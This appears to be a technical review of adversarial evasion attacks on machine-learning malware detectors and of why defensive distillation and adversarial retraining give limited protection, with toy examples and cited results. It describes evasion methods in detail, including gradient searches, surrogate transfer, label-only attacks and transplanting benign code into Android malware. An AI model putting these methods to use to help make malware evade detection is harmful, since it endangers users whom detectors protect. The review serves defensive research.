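# The limits of adversarial training and defensive distillation for malware detectors

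## How learned malware detectors work and how they are evaded

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. For a long time antivirus products recognised it by signatures, which are identifying patterns that analysts extracted from captured samples and added to a database. A signature can only defend against malware that somebody has already caught and studied, as Park and Yener note in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020). To build a learned detector, developers collect many programs labelled "malicious" or "benign", and a training algorithm finds a rule that separates the two groups and also applies to programs nobody has examined. Most modern anti-malware engines, including Windows Defender, use such models, according to Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*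 (2021).

The rule a detector learns has gaps, and malware writers have good reason to look for them. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious program so that the detector labels it benign while it still does its harm. The changed program is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the detector's training data, is a separate problem. Two defences developed for image recognition aim to close the gaps. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Defensive distillation trains a second network of the same design on the softened probabilities of a first, to make the second harder to fool. How well either defence protects a malware detector depends on how the detector represents programs, on what an attacker can change in a program without breaking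 it, and to a large extent on how researchers count success in their tests.

### From a program to a score

A model computes with numbers, so its designers must choose numbers to represent each program. Static features come from reading the file without running it. The best-known set for Android is DREBIN, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Drebin*. It draws on an app's manifest, where every Android app declares what it needs, and on its compiled code. The manifest supplies four groups of text strings: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The code supplies four more: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string found across the collection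 of apps becomes one position in a long vector, set to 1 if an app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Arp and colleagues' vector had about 545,000 positions, nearly all of them 0 for any single app.

Because the strings come from the training apps, the vector's length varies from study to study. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) counted 1.5 million DREBIN features and kept the 10,000 most distinctive. They compared DREBIN's sparse, high-dimensional feature space with the dense, much smaller one of RAMDA, which Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2021). RAMDA has 379 features, all of them permissions, system messages or API calls (requests to functions that the operating system provides). DREBIN is old for the field, but *Reassessing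 feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted the same features from recent apps and found that models using them were still competitive, though somewhat behind those built on API calls.

Other detectors do not use hand-picked features. MalConv, a neural network that Park and Yener describe, reads a file's raw bytes up to a fixed length and learns its own patterns from them. Another family of detectors runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records the system calls it makes, the files it changes, the processes it starts and its network traffic. Collecting this behaviour takes substantial resources. Arp and colleagues wanted a detector that could run on a phone, so they used static analysis and accepted that it cannot rule out malware that disguises its code or loads it later.

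The classifier turns any set of features into a score. Arp and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between two groups so that the margin on either side is as wide as possible. Training gives every feature a weight, positive if the feature suggests malware and negative if it suggests a harmless app, and the detector adds up the weights of the features an app contains. For FakeInstaller, a family of apps that send text messages to premium-rate numbers, the feature with the largest weight was a call that sends a text (1.12), followed by the permission to send texts (0.84). A neural network replaces the sum with layers of computation, but it also produces a score that is compared with a threshold.

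As a simple example, an invented detector has six binary features, *a* to *f*, and a bias of −1, which is a constant it adds to every score. It classifies an app as malware if the total is 0 or more. Feature *a* could represent the permission to send texts and *b* a call that reads the subscriber's identity, while *c* to *f* could represent things that harmless apps tend to contain.

| Feature | Weight | Present in the malware | Can the attacker add it? |
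|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | +3 | yes | already there |
| *b* | +2 | yes | already there |
| *c* | −1 | no | yes |
| *d* | −2 | no | yes |
| *e* | −2 | no | yes |
| *f* | −2 | no | not yet |

The malware contains *a* and *b*, so it scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the detector catches it comfortably.

### Evasion as a search

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, write the attacker's task as a minimisation under constraints. Let x be the feature vector of the malware, x′ the vector after the changes, and f the score. The attacker looks for the x′ with the lowest f(x′), subject to three rules:

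- every entry of x′ is 0 or 1;
- x′ differs from x in at most ε entries, where ε is the attacker's budget;
- no entry of x′ is lower than the same entry of x, so features can appear but cannot vanish.

In the example, an attacker with a budget of two changes cannot evade the detector. The best pair to add is *d* and *e*, which lowers the score to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and 0 still counts as malware. With a budget of three, the attacker can also add *c*, which lowers the score to −1, and the malware evades detection. Of the eight possible subsets of *c*, *d* and *e*, including the empty one, only the full set works. The detector therefore resists attack on this malware at ε = 2 but not at ε = 3, so a claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless it states the budget and the permitted changes.

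An attacker can use the slope of the detector's score along each feature to choose what to change, without trying every combination. In a linear detector, that slope is the feature's weight, so an attacker who knows the weights starts with the permitted features whose weights are most negative. In a neural network, the slope varies from point to point, so the attacker must recompute it at every step. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step down the slope, moves the result back to a permitted vector, and repeats until the score stops falling. Defensive distillation alters the slope that these attacks use.

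PGD may also stop at a poor solution. With three features, one can check all eight possibilities to be certain whether an adversarial example exists. This is infeasible with 10,000 features, so if PGD finds no adversarial example, a better search still might.

### Vectors and working programs

The search described so far changes only a vector of numbers, but the attacker needs a file that runs. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the lists of numbers by which a detector represents programs, from the problem space, the set of actual programs, where every change must leave a working file. For images the two spaces are close, because any pixel can be made slightly lighter or darker and the result is still an image. Park and Yener point out that the same procedure can break a program, even though bytes, like pixels, take values from 0 to 255, because one altered byte in the code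 section may produce an invalid instruction.

With features such as DREBIN's, the gap is wider. Extraction discards most of the program, so many programs share one vector, and some vectors may belong to no working program at all. No general method turns a vector back into a program, which is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must use available transformations, such as adding code to an app. The program must keep its behaviour. It must also be plausible, meaning that a person inspecting it would take it for ordinary software. Finally, the changes must survive any preprocessing the defender does before the file reaches the model, such as deleting redundant code. An adversarial example is realizable if it corresponds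 to a working, plausible program and survives preprocessing.

A fair amount of published work does not meet these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues mention one Android attack that only added lines to the manifest, so a defender could spot and remove permissions that no code uses, and another that broke most of the apps it modified. Their own attack moved slices of code from benign apps into malicious ones. They tested it against a DREBIN classifier and a hardened variant, using a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and obtained an evasive version of every detected malicious app on which their code-transplanting tool ran without an error. Changing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. There is decent but incomplete evidence that the altered apps still worked. The method keeps the added code from ever running, and the researchers installed and started each altered app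 on an emulator, but they could not explore every path through each app.

Working in the problem space makes evasion harder because borrowed code comes with surrounding code, which may set other features to 1. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. In the example, a second malicious program that contains only *a* would score 2. Adding *d* and *e* should bring the score to −2. But if the only code that supplies *e* also contains the call *b*, the score is −2 + 2 = 0, and the detector still catches the program. An attacker can rarely calculate such effects in advance for every program, and so has to search among the available changes.

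Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that the real program imposes. The converse requires the attacker to know transformations that can produce any permitted change to the feature vector without altering anything else. A successful attack on feature vectors may therefore overstate the danger, because there may be no program that matches the altered vector. But a proof that no permitted vector evades the detector covers every program the attacker could build under the same constraints.

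The third rule in the minimisation, that features may be added but not removed, reflects the same practical concerns. A feature that counts towards malware is often there because the malware needs it. An app cannot send premium-rate texts, for example, without some means of sending texts. Adding features is safer, because an extra permission in the manifest or code that never runs leaves the existing functions alone. In the example, an attacker who could delete *a* and add *d* would reach 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 with two changes instead of three. The asymmetry is only a tendency, though, and Melis and colleagues note its limits. If a defender ignores all features from code that never executes, the attacker is pushed into altering code that does, where it is much easier to break something or leave traces.

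### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. Pierazzi and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker knows at most the general kind of features used, and works from the detector's outputs. Everything in between is called grey-box, a range so wide that each study has to define the term for itself. White-box tests follow an old principle of cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works, and are not meant to represent the typical attacker.

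An attacker who doesn't have the detector's weights can train a substitute model (often called a surrogate) and craft an attack against it that may also evade the real detector. The attack is more likely to transfer if the two models have similar decision boundaries. Suppose the substitute in the example has the right weights for *a*, *b* and the bias but gives *c* a weight of −2 and *e* a weight of −3. Adding *c* and *e* brings the substitute's score to −1, so the attack seems to have succeeded. On the real detector, the same program scores 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and is caught.

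The attacker can also query the target directly. If it returns scores, each query shows whether the last change helped. If it returns only a label, the attacker in the example receives the same answer, "malware", for seven of the eight possible choices, and cannot see the score fall from 4 to 0 along the way. A capable attacker can still often succeed without scores or knowledge of the model. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack system that trains by trial and error on a substitute. It learns which changes to make and when to submit the program to the target. In the tests, the substitute's training data differed from the target's, and the target returned only labels. Across seven Android detectors and three feature spaces (DREBIN, RAMDA and APIGraph, which groups API calls that do similar jobs), the attack succeeded on average against 78.8% of the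 malware.

McFadden and colleagues also distinguish an attacker's capability set from the attacker's strategy, which earlier papers tended to conflate. The capability set is the collection of changes an attacker can make to a program without breaking it. In the example, these are adding *c*, *d* or *e*. The strategy is the method for choosing among those changes. If a new attack has both a new strategy and a larger capability set, nobody can tell which made it stronger. The attacker's knowledge of the detector is a separate factor. A white-box attacker with few usable changes may do worse than a black-box attacker with many, so Bostani and colleagues warn against treating the white-box result as the worst case for malware.

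### Counting successes and failures

Two rates describe a detector's clean performance, which is its performance on files that nobody has altered to fool it. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malware that it detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold usually raises both, so a detection rate means little without the operating point, the false-positive rate at which the threshold was set. Arp and colleagues reported that their detector found 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. They considered that false-positive rate acceptable for a phone because the average American smartphone then carried about 40 apps. The commercial scanners in the same comparison had false-positive rates between 0% and 0.3%.

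Many studies report a single number, the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1. It has a drawback for malware work, because it depends on how common malware is in the test. Take the rates of 94% and 1% and apply them to 10,000 files:

| Malware among 10,000 files | Detected | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
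|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 90 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 94 | 99 | 49% | 0.64 |

The detector is the same in both rows. Android research commonly uses tests with 10% malware, but an F1 score from such a test does not apply where malware is rarer. Readers also cannot determine the detector's operating point from the F1 score.

Detectors under attack are also measured by attack success rate, the share of correctly detected malware that evades detection after the attack, and by robust accuracy, the share of attacked malware that is still detected. The two add up to 100% when the attacker starts only from detected malware. Bostani and colleagues, for example, attacked 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught in their original form. They also argue that robust accuracy alone can make a defence look more effective than it is, because some detectors resist an attack fairly well before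 they are hardened. Their relative measure divides the gain in robust accuracy by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 80% both count as 50%.

Starting from detected malware is sensible, since a program the detector already misses doesn't need to be altered, but the resulting robust accuracy leaves out what the detector missed before the attack. If one detector catches 90% of unaltered malware and still catches 40% of that malware under attack, while another catches 60% and still catches 55% of that, the second has the higher robust accuracy. But if every malicious program were altered, and those already missed stayed missed, the first would catch 36% of them and the second 33%.

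In Pierazzi and colleagues' study, a hardened detector missed more malware than the ordinary one even before any attack. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary DREBIN classifier detected 5,330, about 90%. The hardened variant, Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features, detected 4,108, or 69%. The attack success rate does not count these 1,222 additional misses. The researchers had tuned the hardening so that the area under the curve of true positives against false positives would fall by at most 2%. Because that measure averages over all thresholds, it can barely change even when detection at the threshold in use drops sharply. Part of the difference between the two counts could come from where each threshold lay, so they do not show exactly how much detection was lost to hardening. A fair comparison would count the malware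 each classifier misses at the same false-positive rate.

The example detector shows how catching altered malware can cause errors on unaltered programs. Suppose the defender wants to catch the variant with *c*, *d* and *e* added, which scores −1. Lowering the threshold to −1 would catch it, but would also raise an alarm for every program with none of the six features, since the bias alone gives those a score of −1. The defender could instead change the weights of *d* and *e* from −2 to −1, so that they do less to make a program look harmless. The variant then scores 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is above the old threshold of 0. But a harmless program with *b* and *d*, which used to score −1, now scores 0 and becomes a false alarm. If the defender raises the threshold to 1 to prevent this, the detector still catches the variant, whose score equals the new threshold. However, an unaltered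 malicious program with *b* and *c* scores 0 under both sets of weights, so the original detector caught it but the hardened one misses it.

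## Defensive distillation and the difference between small gradients and robustness

Defensive distillation seemed to avoid most of the loss in clean performance that hardening a detector can cause. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a compression method in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one. They made both networks the same size because their aim was resistance to attack. In their tests on images, the defense stopped nearly every attack and barely changed accuracy. It later turned out that the attacks had failed for a numerical reason and that the adversarial examples still existed.

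### Training on softened probabilities

For each input, a classifying network computes a logit for every class, which is a raw score that can take any value. Its last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With logits z₁ to z_N, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_N/T))

T is the temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary network. A higher temperature makes the probabilities softer, meaning closer to equal. In one of Papernot and colleagues' networks, which sorts images into ten classes, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.14 at T = 20.

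Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training example, still at T, and replace each label with the probabilities it produces. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a new network of the same design, the distilled network, on the soft labels at the same T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the distilled network to use.

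Defensive distillation does not change the network's architecture or how fast it runs. It also requires no adversarial examples, so the training does not depend on a particular choice of attack.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect protection. One was that the distilled network trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of ordinary labels. An ordinary label for a badly written 7 gives the digit 7 a probability of 1, so training pushes the probability of every other digit towards 0, however much the image looks like a 1. A teacher might give 0.6 to the 7 and 0.4 to the 1. They argued that training on such soft labels keeps the network from becoming overconfident and from fitting single examples too tightly, and so makes it smoother around them. But they also pointed out that perfect training would only produce a copy of the teacher, because training on soft labels reaches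 its optimum when the distilled network's probabilities equal the teacher's. They attributed the better behaviour of their distilled networks to the imperfection of real training.

The other reason is a calculation of how sensitive the network is to its input. Let g be the sum in the denominator of the softmax. The quotient rule gives the slope of the probability pᵢ along an input feature xⱼ:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · (exp(zᵢ/T) / g²) · Σₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) · exp(zₗ/T)

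For fixed logits, raising the temperature eventually makes every such slope smaller, but a slope can rise first. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a higher temperature always makes the slopes smaller, because of the factor 1/T and because T divides the logits before exponentiation. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p)/T. For a difference of 4, it is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.024 at T = 10 and 0.0025 at T = 100. It rises at first because a higher temperature moves the probability away from 1, to where the curve is steeper.

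A more serious problem is that the calculation describes the network at its training temperature, but the defender uses the network at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to persist because changing the temperature does not change the weights. They added that it does not change the order of the classes either, and acknowledged that this part of the argument needed further formal analysis.

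### The original results on images

The experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, such as ships and cats). For 100 images from each, an attack tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. The attack could change at most 112 input features. Attack success means the share of attempts that produced the intended class.

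| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation had little effect on clean accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR10. No temperature changed accuracy on either dataset by more than 1.37 percentage points.

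Distillation shrank the gradients, the slopes that the attack follows, by a factor of about 10³⁰. The number of CIFAR10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 at T = 100. The factor 1/T in the derivation explains only a 100-fold reduction at that temperature.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness directly, as the smallest share of input features that an attacker must change to get a wrong answer. This share rose from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR10. But they used the same attack to find those changes, so the estimate would also have risen if the attack had become worse at finding them.

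In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) extended the result to the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. The original paper had already argued that distillation would not start an arms race with attackers who adapt, because the known attacks were close to optimal against any network and it was unclear what an attacker could gain from knowing about the defence.

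### Three meanings of "smooth"

The small detector from the previous section shows what can go wrong. If we take its score to be the malware logit minus the benign logit, the probability of malware at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−score/T)), and a score of 0 or more still counts as malware. The malicious program with features *a* and *b* scores 4.

Suppose the defender distils this detector at T = 10 and the training is ideal. The teacher learns weights ten times as large as the ordinary detector's, so dividing its scores by 10 gives the same probabilities, and the distilled network copies the teacher exactly. The weight of *a* is now +30, the weight of *c* is −10, and the bias is −10. When the defender sets T back to 1, the network no longer divides its scores by 10, so the program's score is 40.

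At a score of 4, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is about 0.018. At 40 it is about 4×10⁻¹⁸. An attack that looks for a change in the probability finds almost none. Yet the sign of every score is the same as before, and so is every label:

| Features added | Ordinary score | Ordinary probability of malware | Distilled score | Distilled probability of malware | Label from both |
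|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.98 | 40 | 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁸ | malware |
| *d* | 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | malware |
| *d*, *e* | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | malware |
| *c*, *d*, *e* | −1 | 0.27 | −10 | 0.00005 | benign |

The same three additions evade both detectors, and no smaller set evades either.

Writers on this defence call a network "smooth" for at least three properties. The first is a small gradient at the input, which means that a tiny change to the input barely affects the output. The distilled detector has this property at the original malware. The second is a gently varying probability, which means that the output never changes abruptly anywhere nearby. The distilled detector does worse on this one than the ordinary detector. As the ordinary detector's score goes from 1 to −1, its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, while the distilled detector's falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005.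 The third is a distant decision boundary, which means that the attacker must make many changes to flip the label. Only the third property measures robustness, and distillation has not changed it.

A probability that changes slowly can also have a decision boundary nearby. If the defender divided all the original weights and the bias by 10, the probability would fall only from 0.60 for the unmodified malware to 0.48 with all three additions, but those additions would still evade detection. A low slope at the starting point therefore doesn't limit the attacker by itself. If the slope stays low along every permitted route and the probability starts well above one half, however, the attacker cannot push the probability below one half within the budget.

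Croce and Hein pointed out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that multiplying all of any classifier's logits by a positive number changes none of its decisions, and therefore none of its adversarial examples. But it does change the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the measure of error that attacks usually try to increase. For a correctly classified input, this gradient shrinks towards zero as the multiplier grows.

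### Why the original attack failed

Real training is not ideal, so experiments are needed to show whether distilled networks behave like the example. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained distilled networks on MNIST and measured the logits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. This increase by a factor of about 83 is fairly close to the factor of 100 that the idealised example predicts.

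Papernot and colleagues' attack ranks pixels by their effect on the network's output. Of its two versions, the one they used against distilled networks uses the gradients of the probabilities. With logits this large, the winning probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the remainder to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. In the example, distillation at T = 100 would give a slope of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below the smallest positive number a 32-bit float can hold. A very small slope can still be useful if it isn't rounded to zero. In the distilled example at T = 10, the slope along *d* is still twice the slope along *c*, so an attacker with sufficiently precise arithmetic would rank the features correctly.

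The other version uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it also fails because it gives equal importance to changes in every class's logit. If an unlikely class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability remains practically zero, but the attack may reject a useful pixel because of this change. Larger logits make such irrelevant changes larger.

Carlini and Wagner mainly changed the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached the intended class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed somewhat more pixels. They warned that this was not a fair comparison because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results provide no evidence that distillation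 added protection.

The growth of the logits may also explain a result that had seemed to favour soft labels. Papernot and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with a fixed 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They inferred that distillation's protection came from the teacher's information about which classes resemble each other. But training on such fixed labels without a raised temperature does not push a network to inflate its logits, so the attack would still be able to use its gradients.

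### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that do not use the softmax at all. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) they search for an altered input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of the intended class, −κ)

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling as soon as the intended class has the largest logit. Since f is a difference between logits, its gradient does not vanish when the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1. The choice of function mattered a good deal even on ordinary networks. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had most often recommended, was the worst of the seven candidates.

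These attacks succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation, under three measures of distance: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. For attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong class, the average distances were as follows.

| Data and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
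| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR10, largest change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. The MNIST figures fit that conclusion well, but on CIFAR10 the Euclidean distance rose by about 80%. The number of changed pixels, the closest equivalent to an attacker's budget of added features, rose by less than a fifth on both datasets. All these distances are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller change.

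They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. The old attack's success rate again dropped rapidly as the temperature rose, but temperature had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the new attack (the correlation was −0.05). That distance should have grown if higher temperatures had moved the boundary away from the inputs.

An attack that computes no gradients provides a separate check. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) started from an input that the network already misclassified and moved it step by step towards the original image, keeping only steps that left the label wrong. The attack uses only the network's output labels, so small gradients cannot block it. On networks trained by Carlini and Wagner's procedure, the typical Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial images was about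 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR10. Distillation may therefore have pushed the boundary back a little on CIFAR10, but far less than the fall in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested. Brendel and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method for comparison, and it failed completely on both distilled networks.

But label-only attacks can need many more predictions than attacks that use gradients. On a large image network, a label-only attack needed about 1.2 million predictions to converge, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients. A defence that removes the gradient can therefore slow an attacker even if it removes no adversarial examples.

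### Gradient masking and transfer

Researchers call this failure gradient masking, which means hiding the slope that an attack follows without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, uses the term for a category of defences and shows how to get round them with a substitute model. The attacker trains the substitute on labels from the defended network, but without distillation, so its gradients are not masked. When the fast gradient sign method was applied directly to networks distilled on MNIST at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, it failed, but examples made on the substitute succeeded at every temperature.

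Dividing the logits by T fixed other attacks on distilled networks, but it did not make the fast gradient sign method work directly, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. So vanishing gradients are the main reason the early attacks failed, but may not be the only one.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence through transfer. They raised κ, which makes the search continue past the boundary until the substitute misclassifies the input with high confidence. The input can then evade the real model even if the two models differ somewhat. For instance, the substitute in the previous section gave *c* a weight of −2 and *e* a weight of −3, so adding those two features evaded the substitute but not the real detector. If the attacker also adds *d*, and the substitute has the right weight for it, the substitute's score falls to −3. The real detector then scores −1, and its distilled version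 −10, so the program evades both.

On MNIST, nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, but transfer to a distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made the attack modestly harder, because the attacker needed a more confident adversarial example. A broader review, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), concluded that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the network's wrong predictions in place.

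### A revised version of the defence

Papernot and McDaniel accepted both criticisms. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, kept the idea of training one network on information from another but dropped the high temperature, leaving T at 1 throughout. In place of softened probabilities, the revised method uses a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. The defender runs each training example through the teacher 20 times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and records how much the logits vary. If that variation is σ(x), the new label gives

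- a probability of α · σ(x)/σ_max to an extra "outlier" class, where σ_max is the largest variation in the training data and α is a setting (0.9 in the main test);
- the remaining probability to the correct class.

The distilled network learns to label unfamiliar inputs as outliers. An extra training penalty on the logits is meant to handle very small changes to the input.

On MNIST, the revised network correctly labelled or flagged as outliers a large fraction of the adversarial examples from two older attacks when the changes were fairly small, but protection weakened as the changes grew. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still evaded it over a range of settings. Examples crafted on substitute models succeeded about as often as those crafted directly on the network. This is evidence against gradient masking, because transferred examples would succeed much more often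 than direct ones against a masked network.

The revised method reduced accuracy on clean data more than the original method did, from 98.41% for the same network without the defence to 97.28%. The network assigned fewer than 1% of legitimate images to the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary and offered no formal guarantee. All three attacks were general-purpose, so the results do not show how well the network would resist an attack designed with the outlier class in mind.

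### Evaluations since then

Large logits still distort robustness tests, including tests of defences unrelated to distillation. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR10 network whose gradient vanished for almost every input coordinate, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that PGD with cross-entropy loss still frequently overestimates robustness, partly because of rounding errors, which rescaling the logits reduces.

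Some recent work still reports gains from defensive distillation. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that it reduced attack success by 38%, compared with 58% for adversarial training, and describes the protection as moderate and limited to less aggressive attacks. Gradient masking alone could produce a drop of that size against attacks that rely on the model's output probabilities, so the figure is weak evidence that the decision boundary moved. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that distillation is insufficient by itself and that defenders should combine it with adversarial training and methods for detecting adversarial inputs.

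Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) isolated the effect of temperature in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. They trained networks at high temperatures on the ordinary labels, with no teacher, and then tested and attacked them at T = 1. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on CIFAR10 under PGD from 0% to 94.29%, close to the network's 95.05% on unaltered images. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same limit on changes to each pixel, accuracy rose only from 19.19% to 37.32%.

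A defence that looks almost perfect against one attack but fails on most images against another has probably hidden something the first attack needs. Xuan and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, which is that high-temperature training places an image at nearly the same distance from every wrong class, so an attack that accepts any wrong answer gets a weak gradient pointing in many directions at once. They report that the networks have no such resistance to an attack that aims for one particular wrong class. A detector that only separates malware from benign software has just one wrong class for a malicious program, so an attacker trying to evade it is always aiming for one particular class.

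## How distillation performed on malware data

Between 2016 and 2019, four groups of researchers tested defensive distillation on malware detectors. Their results range from a clear drop in evasion to a detector that could no longer tell malware from harmless files.

### Android apps with added manifest entries

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues ran the first of these tests in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They used the DREBIN collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and represented the apps with 545,333 binary features. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Because only 4.3% of the apps are malware, they raised the proportion of malware in the training batches to between 30% and 50% for the defence experiments.

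The attack computes how steeply the benign probability rises with each feature that an app lacks, adds the feature with the steepest rise, and repeats. It could add at most 20 features, all of them manifest entries, which do not change the app's code. Malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average, and a quarter of them have more than 83, so 20 additions do not give a typical one an unusually large number of features.

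Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 63% to 69% of the detected malware, depending on the share of malware in the training data (64% when that share was 40%). Distillation cut the success rate to around 40%, and to 38.5% in the best case. The average number of features the attack added hardly changed, at 14 to 16.

The distilled networks were also worse on unaltered files. They missed far more malware, and in one setting the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 6.4%. Their overall accuracy was 93% to 95%, lower than the 95.7% that a detector would score on this collection by calling every app benign.

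These extra misses make the distilled network worse at detecting unaltered malware and offset part of its gain against altered malware. At a 40% malware share, the undefended network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, so it would catch about 33% if attackers altered every malicious app. A distilled network with an attack success rate of 38.5% would catch more than that unless it missed over 46% of unaltered malware.

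### A single round of retraining

Grosse and colleagues also tried a simpler defense, adversarial retraining. They crafted adversarial examples against the trained network, mixed 20, 100 or 250 of them with benign apps, and trained the network on the mix for one more epoch.

At a malware share of 30%, retraining with 100 examples reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 67%, but with 250 examples the rate rose to as much as 79%. At a share of 50%, only the largest batch lowered the rate, from 69% to 68%. Even the six-point drop may be noise, because the paper's main results list 63%, not 73%, for an undefended network with the same layers and malware share. That ten-point difference is larger than the improvement from retraining.

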